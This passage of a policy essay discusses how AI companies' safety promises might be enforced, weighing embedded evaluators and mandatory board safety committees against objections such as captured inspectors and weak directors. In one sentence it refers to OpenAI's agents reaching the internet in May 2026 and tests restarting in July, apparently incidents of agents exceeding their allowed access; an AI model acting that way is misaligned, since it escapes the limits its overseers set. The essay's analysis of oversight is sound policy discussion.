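Bonta's case suggests how a voluntary promise might become partly enforceable. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor and a board committee check its models when they don't, an attorney general can call the statement misleading. But a careful lawyer would then advise the company to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

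### Embedded evaluators and mandatory committees

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could have noticed in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, or asked in July why the tests were restarting, while an outsider who sees only a finished model would have missed both.

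The objection is that companies would choose their own inspectors. A developer that pays the evaluators, decides what they see and can end the arrangement has plenty of influence over them without asking them to lie. Evaluators who share an office with employees for a year also tend to become friendly with them. An evaluator who finds a problem cannot stop a release and has to tell someone with authority, so her usefulness to a board depends on whether she reports to the executives or can go straight to the directors. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by approving the evaluators and requiring the company to explain any dismissal.

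Fan and Nguyen would make safety committees on AI companies' boards mandatory. The nearest existing model is the audit committee, which American law has required of most listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Its members must be independent directors. They hire and oversee the company's auditor, receive complaints from staff about the accounts, and can pay for their own advisers. A safety committee with equivalent powers would not have to rely on executives for information, and an ordinary board could no longer abolish it by passing a resolution.

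Boeing's board had a safety committee and received regular reports on the lapse behind the door plug accident, yet the lapse continued. A legislature that requires directors to meet and read reports still cannot make them refuse a profitable product. A safety committee might even weaken oversight if the other directors came to regard safety as somebody else's job. There is also a shortage of people who understand advanced models and have no financial tie to a developer.

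These objections are more about what powers a committee should have than about whether to require one. A mandatory committee that only received reports would give most developers little beyond what the better-run ones already have. If the law also required the committee's approval before a release, executives could not release a model just because no director had objected in time. An official could check for a recorded vote without judging the model herself. The requirement would have to apply to private companies as well as listed ones, because OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on an exchange.
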